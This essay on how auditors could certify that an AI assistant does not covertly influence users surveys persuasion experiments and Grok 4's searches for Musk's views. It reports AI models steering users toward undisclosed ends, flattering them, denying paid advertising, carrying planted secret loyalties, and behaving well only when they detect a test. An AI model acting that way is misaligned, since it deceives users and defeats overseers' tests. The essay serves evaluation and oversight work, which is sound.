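# How to certify that an AI assistant does not covertly influence its users

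## What a certificate of no covert influence would have to claim

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trains on large amounts of text and then tunes to be useful. An operator, often a different company, puts the model into a product and usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user does not normally see. The user is whoever types the question. Third parties are the other people the output reaches, such as a colleague who receives an email the assistant drafted.

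Covert influence is a change in someone's beliefs or actions that serves an end the system or its makers have not disclosed to that person. A simple case is a bank that tells its chatbot to promote the bank's own fund and doesn't tell customers it has done so.

Evaluations, audits and certificates could each help establish whether an assistant covertly influences its users. An evaluation measures something about a model, such as how often it flatters people. In an audit, someone independent of the developer checks the assistant, and may run evaluations, read documents and question staff. A certificate is a public statement based on such checks, and it needs to specify which version of the assistant and which uses it covers, and when it expires. The public may learn little from even an accurate evaluation, because the product people use may have a different system prompt or a newer model.

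### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence, the broadest term here, covers anything that changes what a person believes or does. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) sort its forms by how they affect the person's decision-making. Persuasion, in their narrow sense, offers reasons or incentives that the person can weigh. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, and the person knows this is happening. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which steers a decision without the person's awareness, usually by exploiting a weakness in how people decide. Deception, which means causing false beliefs, is one way to manipulate someone, but true statements can also be used to manipulate.

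In their example, you love martinis but worry about your weight, and you plan an evening of drinking that you agree is a bad idea. Your friends secretly arrange for you to see articles they share about the calories in alcohol, and you stay sober. The articles are true and you endorse the result, but Susser and colleagues still count this as manipulation, because your friends secretly steered your decision to fit their own plan. If they had openly tempted you with martinis instead, you would have known what they were doing and could have resisted.

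The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to pin down. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people can guess why the warnings are there and roughly how they work. But if it emerged that the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings to move people from smoking to drinking, they argue, the influence would be hidden in the sense that matters. This example is helpful for a certificate because the public doesn't know the warnings' real purpose. Nobody expects an assistant to explain the cognitive science behind each sentence.

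Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys the rival accounts and points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss but still seem manipulative. (Noggle's own theory is that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, which can be faulty beliefs, faulty emotions or choices against one's better judgement.) Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is either coercion or a bad reason rather than manipulation, which seems unconvincing.

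A certificate of no covert influence would have to claim that the assistant does not influence users toward undisclosed ends. This is different from claiming that it does not manipulate them, since manipulation works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, whether or not the person notices. A companion app that openly begs a lonely user not to log off is manipulative, but it hides nothing, so the certificate alone would not rule it out. The certificate would have to rule out an assistant that gives voters arguments for only one candidate because of an instruction they don't know about. Even if every argument is true and relevant, that assistant influences voters covertly, though it may never manipulate anyone in the ordinary sense.

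A certifier also needs definitions that apply to observable conduct. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it is intentionally hidden and succeeds, but they concede that success often cannot be proved. They therefore turn to "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define manipulation by AI in a similar way in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. This definition requires neither intent nor proof that anyone changed their mind. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that real cases can mix manipulation with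 legitimate persuasion, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence about exercise and also shames the client's body. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found that how often a model attempts manipulation (its propensity) does not reliably predict how much it influences people (its efficacy).

### Why the claim has to be comparative

Nobody could honestly certify that an assistant has no influence, because it is meant to influence users by informing them. Someone who asks whether two medicines interact, and learns that they do, changes their mind and probably their behaviour.

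Neutral presentation would not avoid this problem, because there may be no neutral presentation. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and a surgeon who gives both has to put one first. Some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear "90% survive" than when they hear "10% die". Since some framing is unavoidable, some defenders of nudges infer that choosing the frame on purpose is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that a man on a packed subway train is bound to bump into people, but that this does not excuse him if he uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

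So the claim has to be that the assistant moves people no differently from a version that serves only disclosed ends. Call the assistant A and the reference version R, and suppose R is just as capable and well informed. For a situation s, meaning a kind of user with a kind of question, let m_A(s) be the average change in some belief or action after talking to A, and m_R(s) the same for R. The certificate would then claim

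|m_A(s) − m_R(s)| ≤ δ, for every s in scope,

where δ is a margin that the certifier publishes in advance. The margin cannot be zero, since any measurement on people has noise in it. The words "for every s" carry a lot of weight. An assistant that pushed a poor investment only on users who had just inherited money would look innocent on an average over everybody.

Nobody has R, a copy of A with the hidden ends removed, so testers have to use stand-ins, all of which have limitations. Deleting the operator's system prompt reveals influence that the operator asked for, but not influence that came from training. A matched control, which asks the same question about a different company or politician, detects favouritism only towards the names that testers thought to swap. Another developer's model may differ from A simply because it knows more, or it may influence users in the same way.

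The certificate would also have to define "disclosed ends". Developers now publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lays out how its model Claude should weigh the interests of Anthropic, operators and users. Anthropic argues that publication lets people tell which behaviours are intended. An auditor can compare the assistant's behaviour with these documents, but they record the developer's intentions and will not include an operator's commission arrangements. Few users read them, so publishing a rule is also weaker than telling the person it affects. A strict certificate would list the ends and state where in the product the user learns of them.

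### Where covert influence comes from

The most obvious source of covert influence is a deliberate instruction. A developer or operator who wants to sell something or favour a candidate writes that preference into the system prompt or trains it into the model. The company holds the prompts, contracts and training guidelines, so an auditor who can demand these documents may learn more than one who can only question the chatbot.

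An insider or an attacker might instead plant a secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state (the principal). This influence is also intentional, but whoever planted it may be hiding it from the developer as well as from users. The developer's documents may then contain no trace of it, and its staff may sincerely deny that it exists, so the evidence has to come from the model and its training data. According to the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, people can already train such loyalties into models with downloadable weights, in forms that audits miss if they only query the model.

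A model can learn habits that influence users without anyone scheming. Developers tune models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like agreement, so the model learns to flatter. El-Sayed and colleagues list flattery and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) among the features that build trust and so make later persuasion easier. They cite a 2023 finding that larger models agreed with users more, even about incorrect sums. Flattery counts as covert influence if it serves an interest that users weren't told about, such as keeping them subscribed. If it serves nobody's interest, it is a defect, perhaps a manipulative one, but falls outside the definition. In both cases the evidence is mostly statistical and fairly easy to gather, because the habit appears in ordinary conversations and nobody is concealing it.

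Finally, a model might pursue goals that nobody chose, such as its own continued operation, and steer people to serve them. Any intent, if that is the right word, would be the model's, so there would be no incriminating emails to find. A model that can recognise a test also has a reason to behave well during it, which makes good behaviour under test weaker evidence. There may also be no outside beneficiary to look for. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* contrasts this with a secret loyalty, which serves a specific principal and so gives defenders somewhere to start.

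### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, and within days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before stating its own. The programmer Simon Willison bought an account to check, and asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine (Willison 2025, *Grok*). The reasoning trace, which the product shows to users, included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and Grok answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

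Willison looked for an instruction behind this and found none. Grok recited its system prompt on request, and the prompt told it to find sources representing all sides of a controversy but did not mention Musk. His best guess was that the model had inferred the behavior from the facts that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI. The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. When he asked whom *one* should support, Grok exceeded the one-word limit and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side.

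The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none for a question about the best type of mango. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the pattern with a question about colonising Mars. By 13 July xAI had added a note to the system prompt saying that this was not "the desired policy" and that a fix to the underlying model was coming. Two days later xAI explained that when someone asked Grok what it thought, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

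If an auditor had had to decide that week whether to certify Grok 4, and the test had been intent, Grok 4 would have passed. xAI called the behaviour unintended, and Willison thought that was probably right, but an outsider had no way to confirm it. A user couldn't have told whether the cause was a planted loyalty, an undisclosed instruction or an accident of training, because each could have produced the same search and the same one-word answer.

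Philosophers are split on whether manipulation requires intent. Susser and colleagues say it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry sets out weaker conditions, such as Marcia Baron's view that it is enough to want to get one's way and be reckless about how. It also describes an algorithm that tries out many versions of a website, keeps whatever raises engagement, and ends up with tricks we would call manipulation if a person had picked them. One proposal is to call the algorithm manipulative when its designer did not take enough care to prevent this. That would suit a certificate, since a developer can produce evidence of care much more easily than evidence of good intentions.

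Testing only for an effect on users works no better. None of these reports measured whether Grok's answers changed anyone's mind, and a chatbot's one-word verdict may well change very few minds about that conflict. If proof of an effect were required, someone would have to run an experiment on each topic before anyone could object. An honest assistant that argues well would also fail a test that measured only its effect, with no comparison.

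The remaining condition, disclosure, is harder to judge. Anyone who opened the trace could see the search, but the answer did not mention Musk, and nothing in the system prompt would have led a reader to expect him. The Decoder noted that xAI had published no system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and test results. A critic named Marks told Fortune (2025) that the model was showing undocumented behaviours.

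The most workable rule seems to be to require disclosure of what influences an assistant's answers, and to use differences in its behaviour as evidence of that influence. Grok 4 fails this rule, whether or not anybody planned it, because its political answers sometimes depended on who owned xAI and the company had not told users. The size of the effect on users helps to set the margin δ. Intent matters afterwards, for assigning blame and deciding where else to look.

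### Would the influence survive disclosure?

A quick test for this standard is whether the influence would still work if the user knew about it. In its constitution, Anthropic gives Claude a similar rule of thumb, which is to treat any discomfort about disclosing how it is influencing someone as a sign that something has gone wrong. OpenAI says in its summary of the Model Spec that its models should avoid steering users with an agenda, but it does not include such a test.

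This is sensible advice for a well-meaning model, but it provides no evidence about a model with a planted loyalty, which will not report itself. An auditor can run the test from outside by telling a random half of the users what end the assistant serves, then comparing how much it influences each group. If the influence works "only because the person is unaware", as Alan Strudler puts it in a passage Noggle quotes, the informed group should be influenced less.

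People who learn that a bank earns a commission may start to discount good advice, so a gap does not prove that the advice was bad. Nagging works even on people who know what the nagger wants, so manipulation can occur without a gap. The auditor also has to know about a hidden interest in order to reveal it, so the test is useful for known interests, such as commissions and sponsorships, but nearly useless for a principal whom nobody suspects.

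### Turning the claim into tests

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, has already written testable claims for AI financial products. Its *Consumer Finance AI Standard* sets nine principles and breaks each into criteria, indicators and evaluation procedures. The fourth principle, "Honesty and Non-Manipulation", prohibits a product from using psychological techniques, nudges or cognitive biases to influence financial decisions in ways that benefit the company or third parties. The table below lists shortened criteria from that principle on the left and one way an auditor might check each on the right.

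| Criterion in the standard | A possible test |
| --- | --- |
| No fabricated urgency, false scarcity or manufactured social proof | Check every deadline and every "most customers choose this" against the facts |
| No using a customer's anxiety or past losses to increase sales pressure | Ask the same question with and without a sentence about feeling anxious, and count the sales pitches |
| No steering towards higher-margin products by framing, anchoring or defaults without disclosure | Swap the profit margins of two otherwise identical products and see whether the recommendation follows the money |
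| No using personal profiles to target individual weaknesses | Ask from accounts with different histories but the same finances |
| Same substance whoever asks and however they phrase it | Vary the tone, the wording and the user's stated politics |

The margin test checks the comparative claim on a small scale. The reference version is the same assistant, given the same two products but with the profits reversed. The test works because in finance the likely beneficiary is known and its interest can be measured in money.

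The consistency criterion needs more care. Consumer Reports says that demographic signals should not alter the substance of financial guidance, but a 25-year-old and a 64-year-old should get different advice about pensions. Testers have to hold constant every fact relevant to the right answer and vary only those that should make no difference, and someone has to decide which facts are which. The standard also asks companies to disclose whether they tested for sycophancy, how they fine-tuned the model and whether they monitor it after release. A companion article in Open Banker explains that the standard is meant to measure what a product does to the person using it, whereas older tests measure what a model can do. It adds that either kind of test fails if it is run only once, in a controlled setting, on software that detects it is being tested.

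A general-purpose assistant is harder to test, because the list of possible beneficiaries has no obvious end. The same method can still work once a tester suspects a particular beneficiary. For Grok 4, a tester could have told the model that another company had built it and watched whose posts it searched for. The tester would also have needed the right wording, since when Willison asked "who should one support", Grok 4 produced a table of arguments and showed no sign of deference to Musk.

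## Measuring how far an assistant moves its users

Swapping profit margins, or telling a model that another company built it, can reveal a slant in what an assistant writes, but not whether the slant changes anyone's mind. The quantity in the comparative claim, m_A(s), is an average change in people, so measuring it requires a randomised experiment on them.

### How the experiment works

The researchers first ask participants to rate, usually from 0 to 100, how strongly they hold a view, such as that police should use live facial recognition. A computer then randomly assigns some participants to talk with the assistant and the rest to a control, such as a chat about travel or a page of text. Afterwards everyone gives their view again, and in the better studies they also make a choice that costs them something, like donating part of their pay. Finally, the researchers debrief participants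 by telling them what the assistant was trying to do and correcting anything false.

People's answers drift for reasons unrelated to the assistant, for example because they have had ten minutes to think. Random assignment spreads this drift evenly across the groups, so the difference between the groups estimates the effect of the conversation. How to interpret that difference depends on the control. If the control group chats about travel, the difference includes everything the other participants learned about the topic. Having the control group read a text that argues for the same side narrows the difference to what the conversation added. A certifier would want the control group to use the reference version R, but none of the experiments below did this.

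### Google DeepMind's nine studies

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most thorough experiment on manipulation so far. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the US (3,749 participants), the UK (3,590) and India (2,762).

In the policy studies, participants considered a national policy. In finance, they split an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other safer. About a third of participants talked to a model whose system prompt gave it a covert goal, such as turning the participant against the policy, and told it to use manipulative techniques (explicit steering). Another third talked to a model that had a covert goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not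 to deceive or invent facts (non-explicit steering). The remaining third turned over information cards instead of talking to an AI. The cards also favoured one side, so the study measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint of the scale towards the model's goal, and as strengthened if someone who already leaned that way moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end. Participants then faced two choices that seemed real. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and give some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance and health studies, they could ask to see an adviser. They could also stake a further bonus on their chosen funds in finance, or trade their bonus for a trial of the supplement in health. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers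 barred participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. The debriefing included a video and a compulsory quiz.

The table gives odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't, and a ratio of 2 means the conversation doubled those odds relative to the cards. In each cell, the first figure is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

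| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief strengthened | 1.46† / 1.39† | 4.76† / 3.53† | 1.04 / 0.73† |
| Belief flipped | 2.10† / 1.83† | 3.44† / 3.05† | 1.42† / 0.79 |
| Petition signed or adviser requested | 1.34† / 1.25† | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money committed | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52† / 1.38† | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The effects in finance were large. Among participants who initially preferred the fund the model was not promoting, 65% of those who talked to the explicitly steered model ended up with most of their money in the promoted fund, compared with 62% with non-explicit steering and 35% with the cards. Talking to the model also led more people to stake their bonus, 62% with explicit steering and 60% with non-explicit steering, compared with 52% with the cards.

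On health, the model with non-explicit steering strengthened beliefs less than the cards did. This may be partly because the health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, which made them unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model repetitive on health and rated it less knowledgeable, which the researchers think may be a side effect of its safety training. So a good result in one domain is weak evidence about another. The same is true of countries, since participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

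### Why transcripts are not enough

Counting manipulative passages in an assistant's conversations takes much less work than measuring its effect on users, but the count may not show how far the assistant moves them. For the policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two versions flipped similar shares of opposed participants, 49% and 46% respectively, and none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between them.

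Some of the cues may backfire. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while those that maligned other groups or cast doubt on outside sources were associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear because the participant is already resisting. The most likely explanation is that both versions moved people mainly by ordinary one-sided argument, which isn't on the list of cues.

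The finding applies only to the policy studies, because the researchers didn't count cues in the others. In health, explicit steering flipped 55% of opposed participants and non-explicit steering 41%, so instructions to manipulate do sometimes make an assistant more persuasive. The cue counts are also uncertain, because the judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human labels on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set.

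An evaluator could still use transcripts alone to certify how often an assistant tries to pressure people, which matters because attempted manipulation is objectionable even if it fails. But transcripts alone would not show how far the assistant moved people. An assistant that politely gave every customer four good reasons to buy the bank's own fund would score zero on all eight cues, however many of them it persuaded.

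### Assistants with no instruction to persuade

Both kinds of steering in the Google DeepMind study gave the model a covert goal, so the study shows what the model can do for an operator who wants to steer people, not how much an uninstructed assistant covertly influences them. The closest it comes to ordinary use is a set of simulated conversations in which another language model played the participant, so they could not show influence on real people. When the researchers told Gemini simply to help this participant decide, cues appeared in 1.9% of responses, compared with 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 64.5% under explicit steering.

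In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied a setting closer to everyday use. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, which were given only a minimal prompt to act as discussion partners. Three quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals from a set of 65, and the rest talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views.

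To judge whether this influence was healthy, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss an issue in small groups. Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction after a chatbot conversation as they had in the polls. The travel group showed no such pattern. Opinions also spread slightly further apart after the chatbot conversations, whereas the polls had brought them closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest flattery could be the reason but did not test this.

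This is mildly reassuring about political influence in general. It is weak evidence against covert influence, because a correlation across 65 proposals could persist even if the models strongly influenced users on two of them, and someone with a hidden aim might need only those two. Hewitt and colleagues say that a departure from the polls that benefits the model's maker would be especially concerning, and half of their topics were about how chatbots should behave, in which developers have a stake. The six models also had very similar effects, which would be expected if none had a slant or if all shared one.

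### How persuasive current models are

Models can now shift people's opinions considerably when instructed to, so hidden influence can't be dismissed on the grounds that models are unpersuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from UK adults who talked with one of 19 models about 707 political issues. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale.

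Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. The average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be persuasive. But it also made the models less truthful. The share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen candidate replies would be most persuasive. Using it to select replies raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. A persuasive assistant with a hidden purpose can therefore be built outside a leading laboratory.

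People's views of candidates are harder to change than their views of policies. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had chatbots campaign for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris with 2,306 American participants before the 2024 election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump on average, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved around 10 points.

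*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with human persuaders so far, covering 18,978 conversations. In the first two of its four studies, AI moved attitudes by about 14 points. Members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3, although the debaters chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. In a further test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI increased the average gift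 by about 21 pence compared with a control chat, and a conversation with canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) offers some contrary evidence. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements and found no sign that the chatbot was more persuasive. But the model is old, and the result shows only how the chatbot compares with an advertisement, not whether it has an effect. A better reason for caution is that nearly all of these participants were paid to take part in a political conversation, which few people would do unprompted.

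An auditor who measures only opinions may miss an assistant that gets people to act on opinions they already hold. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people and counted signatures on real petitions, which required a name and an email address. Conversations with AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Of eight approaches, the fact-heavy one was the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures. The first experiment compared only 15 versions, so it could have missed a moderate link between changing attitudes and producing signatures.

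Most of these figures may also understate what a covert persuader could do. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation offered some protection, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people resist a model they believe to be partisan. If suspicion protects people, an assistant that gives them no reason for suspicion should have more influence.

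### What developers report about manipulation

Some developers now publish manipulation results when they release a model. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, to cover models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The company tests for manipulation with human experiments like those described above, though it still calls its threshold for manipulation exploratory (Google DeepMind, 2026).

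Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether the model can run an influence campaign on its own. A "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, scored in the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic adds that the test relies on simulation and appears saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the top to tell strong models apart. OpenAI has a rule against steering users with an agenda, but the rule does not measure how far users are moved.

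These tests measure what a model could do for someone who wanted to misuse it, whereas a certificate has to state what the released assistant does when a customer asks it an ordinary question. A test result could support a certificate on its own only if it showed that the model was so unpersuasive that its intentions didn't matter. A high score rules out that argument, but it isn't evidence that the assistant is steering anybody.

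### Whether users would notice

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) suggests that an auditor can't avoid the expense of experiments by asking users instead. In the study, 179 people who thought they were assessing a chatbot's personality each used one of three chatbots. One had no advertising, another worked sponsored products into its answers without saying so, and the third did the same but added a small "Sponsored" link. Each chatbot came in two versions, one built on GPT-4o and the other on the older GPT-3.5.

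Advertised products came up nearly eight times in the average conversation, even in a cover letter for a teaching job, which praised the design tool Canva. Between two thirds and seven eighths of the people who got advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. One person assumed that Coursera and LinkedIn were mentioned because they were popular and trustworthy. Of the 58 people who got the version with labelled advertisements, 29 neither noticed nor clicked the label, and only 4 clicked it.

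Users rated the GPT-4o chatbot with hidden advertising as more credible and more helpful than the one without advertising, in some cases because they mistook the sponsored links for references. Each group had only about 30 people, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study, but the result is enough to show that user satisfaction is poor evidence of an assistant's honesty.

The larger experiments had similar results. In the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. In DeliberationBench, participants rated the six models quite differently, although the models had moved their opinions by about the same amount.

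Surveys can show whether people saw a disclosure, understood it and minded what they learned from it. Complaints are useful leads. Users were the first to spot Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions, and about 18 people in the advertising experiment asked the chatbot about its advertising. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. But people complain only about what they notice, so a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that an assistant has no covert influence.

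### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If a developer's experiment finds no significant difference between its assistant and the reference version, the study may simply have been too small or noisy to detect one. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it, which is rare in a small, noisy study. A developer who wanted this result could therefore get it by recruiting fewer people.

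The donation results in the Google DeepMind policy studies show that a non-significant difference does not rule out a sizable effect. Of the participants who talked to the model with non-explicit steering, 14.6% gave money, compared with 12.1% of those who read the cards. The difference was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval calculated from the published counts runs from a tiny fall to a rise of about 5 percentage points, which would mean roughly 40% more donors.

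An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the assistant differs from the reference by at least the margin δ unless the data show otherwise. The tester runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of +δ or more and the other to rule out a difference of −δ or less, and the assistant passes only if both are ruled out. When each test allows a 5% risk of error, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. Small studies have wide intervals, so an assistant tested in one now fails. For the donations, the 90% interval reaches 4.8 points, so the assistant would just pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 4.

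If the true difference is zero, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n ≈ 2σ²(z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)²/δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, α is the risk of passing an assistant whose true effect is exactly at the margin, and β is the risk of failing one that has no effect. The z terms are cut-off points of the normal distribution. With α = 0.05 and 80% power (β = 0.2), they are 1.645 and 1.282, and the square of their sum is about 8.56. If σ = 25 on a 100-point scale, ruling out a 5-point shift requires about 430 people per group, and ruling out a 1-point shift requires about 10,700. Recording beliefs beforehand reduces these numbers. If people's first and second answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variance, and the 1-point test requires about 3,850 people per group.

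The 5-point test is practical to run, but 5 points is a wide margin. The American election chatbots moved opposing voters by about 4 and 2.3 points while openly campaigning, so a certifier using a 5-point margin could pass a chatbot that secretly campaigned just as effectively. A hidden slant in an otherwise helpful assistant would probably have an even smaller effect.

The certificate also has to hold for every situation in scope. If a tester covers nine situations, as in the Google DeepMind study, and tests each one separately with 80% power, an assistant with no hidden influence would pass all nine only about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). Raising that chance to 80% requires about 760 people per group for the 5-point margin, or nearly 14,000 in total. A large company could run a study of that size, but nine situations are very few for a general-purpose assistant, and the tests could miss a behaviour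 that appears only in rare circumstances.

### Effects that build up over months

A single conversation is also a poor model of how people use an assistant. Someone may consult one every day for a year, and each answer could be slanted too slightly for any experiment of realistic size to detect.

Existing follow-ups measure how long the effect of one conversation lasts. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A user who comes back every week, however, is influenced again before the effect of the last conversation has worn off.

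As a rough calculation, suppose each weekly conversation moves someone by half a point, and 40% of any shift survives a month, which means about 81% survives a week. If the shifts simply add up, the total levels off at 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.6 points, five times what a one-session study would measure. This figure is unreliable because people may stop responding to an argument they have heard before, or they may come to trust the assistant more and respond more strongly. None of the experiments above tested repeated use, so they don't show which happens.

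Measuring how far an assistant moves its users would take a trial that randomly assigns people to the assistant or a reference version for several months and records their beliefs and choices at intervals. People who find the assistant pushy may drop out first, which would make it seem less influential than it is. Participants also talk to each other and use other chatbots, which blurs the comparison. And the developer may replace the model before the trial ends, in which case the results would describe a version no longer in use. Monitoring real conversations after release could cover longer periods, but without random assignment it is much harder to tell which changes the assistant caused.

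## Influence on people and models outside the conversation

An assistant's output often reaches people and models other than its user. People paste its paragraphs into emails and public comments, let it haggle with sellers, and train other models on its answers. An experiment that measures only the user's beliefs misses any influence through these routes, so a certificate that covers third parties needs separate evidence for each one.

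| Route | Whom it affects | What they usually know | What an auditor could sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text the user passes on | Readers, and the writer too | Readers may not know an assistant helped, and writers rarely notice a slant | The user's notes, every suggestion the assistant made, and the text as sent |
| Actions for the user | Buyers, sellers and others the assistant deals with, and the user | They see an offer or a purchase, but not the instructions behind it | Full message logs, final terms, and the options the assistant passed over |
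| Output used for training | Developers of the new model, and its users | Developers may know where the data came from, but not what traits came with it | The training data, and small test models trained on it |

### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some participants wrote with an assistant configured to argue one side. Afterwards, all participants answered a survey about social media, and 500 other people judged which opinions the posts expressed. The assistant affected both the posts and what the writers said they believed.

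Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published two further experiments in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, which shows the effect of the arguments alone.

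People who had suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people with suggestions accepted none of them, but their attitudes shifted too. An auditor therefore needs a record of every suggestion that appeared on the screen, because collecting only finished documents would miss part of the influence.

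The second experiment used GPT-4 and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's opinion changed. They warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others straight afterwards, but neither made any difference to the shift in opinions. Most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. A general warning did offer some protection against persuasive chatbots in an earlier study, so perhaps people guard against an opponent's argument but not against text that completes their own sentence. Neither experiment tested whether the shift lasts.

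### From the writer to the readers

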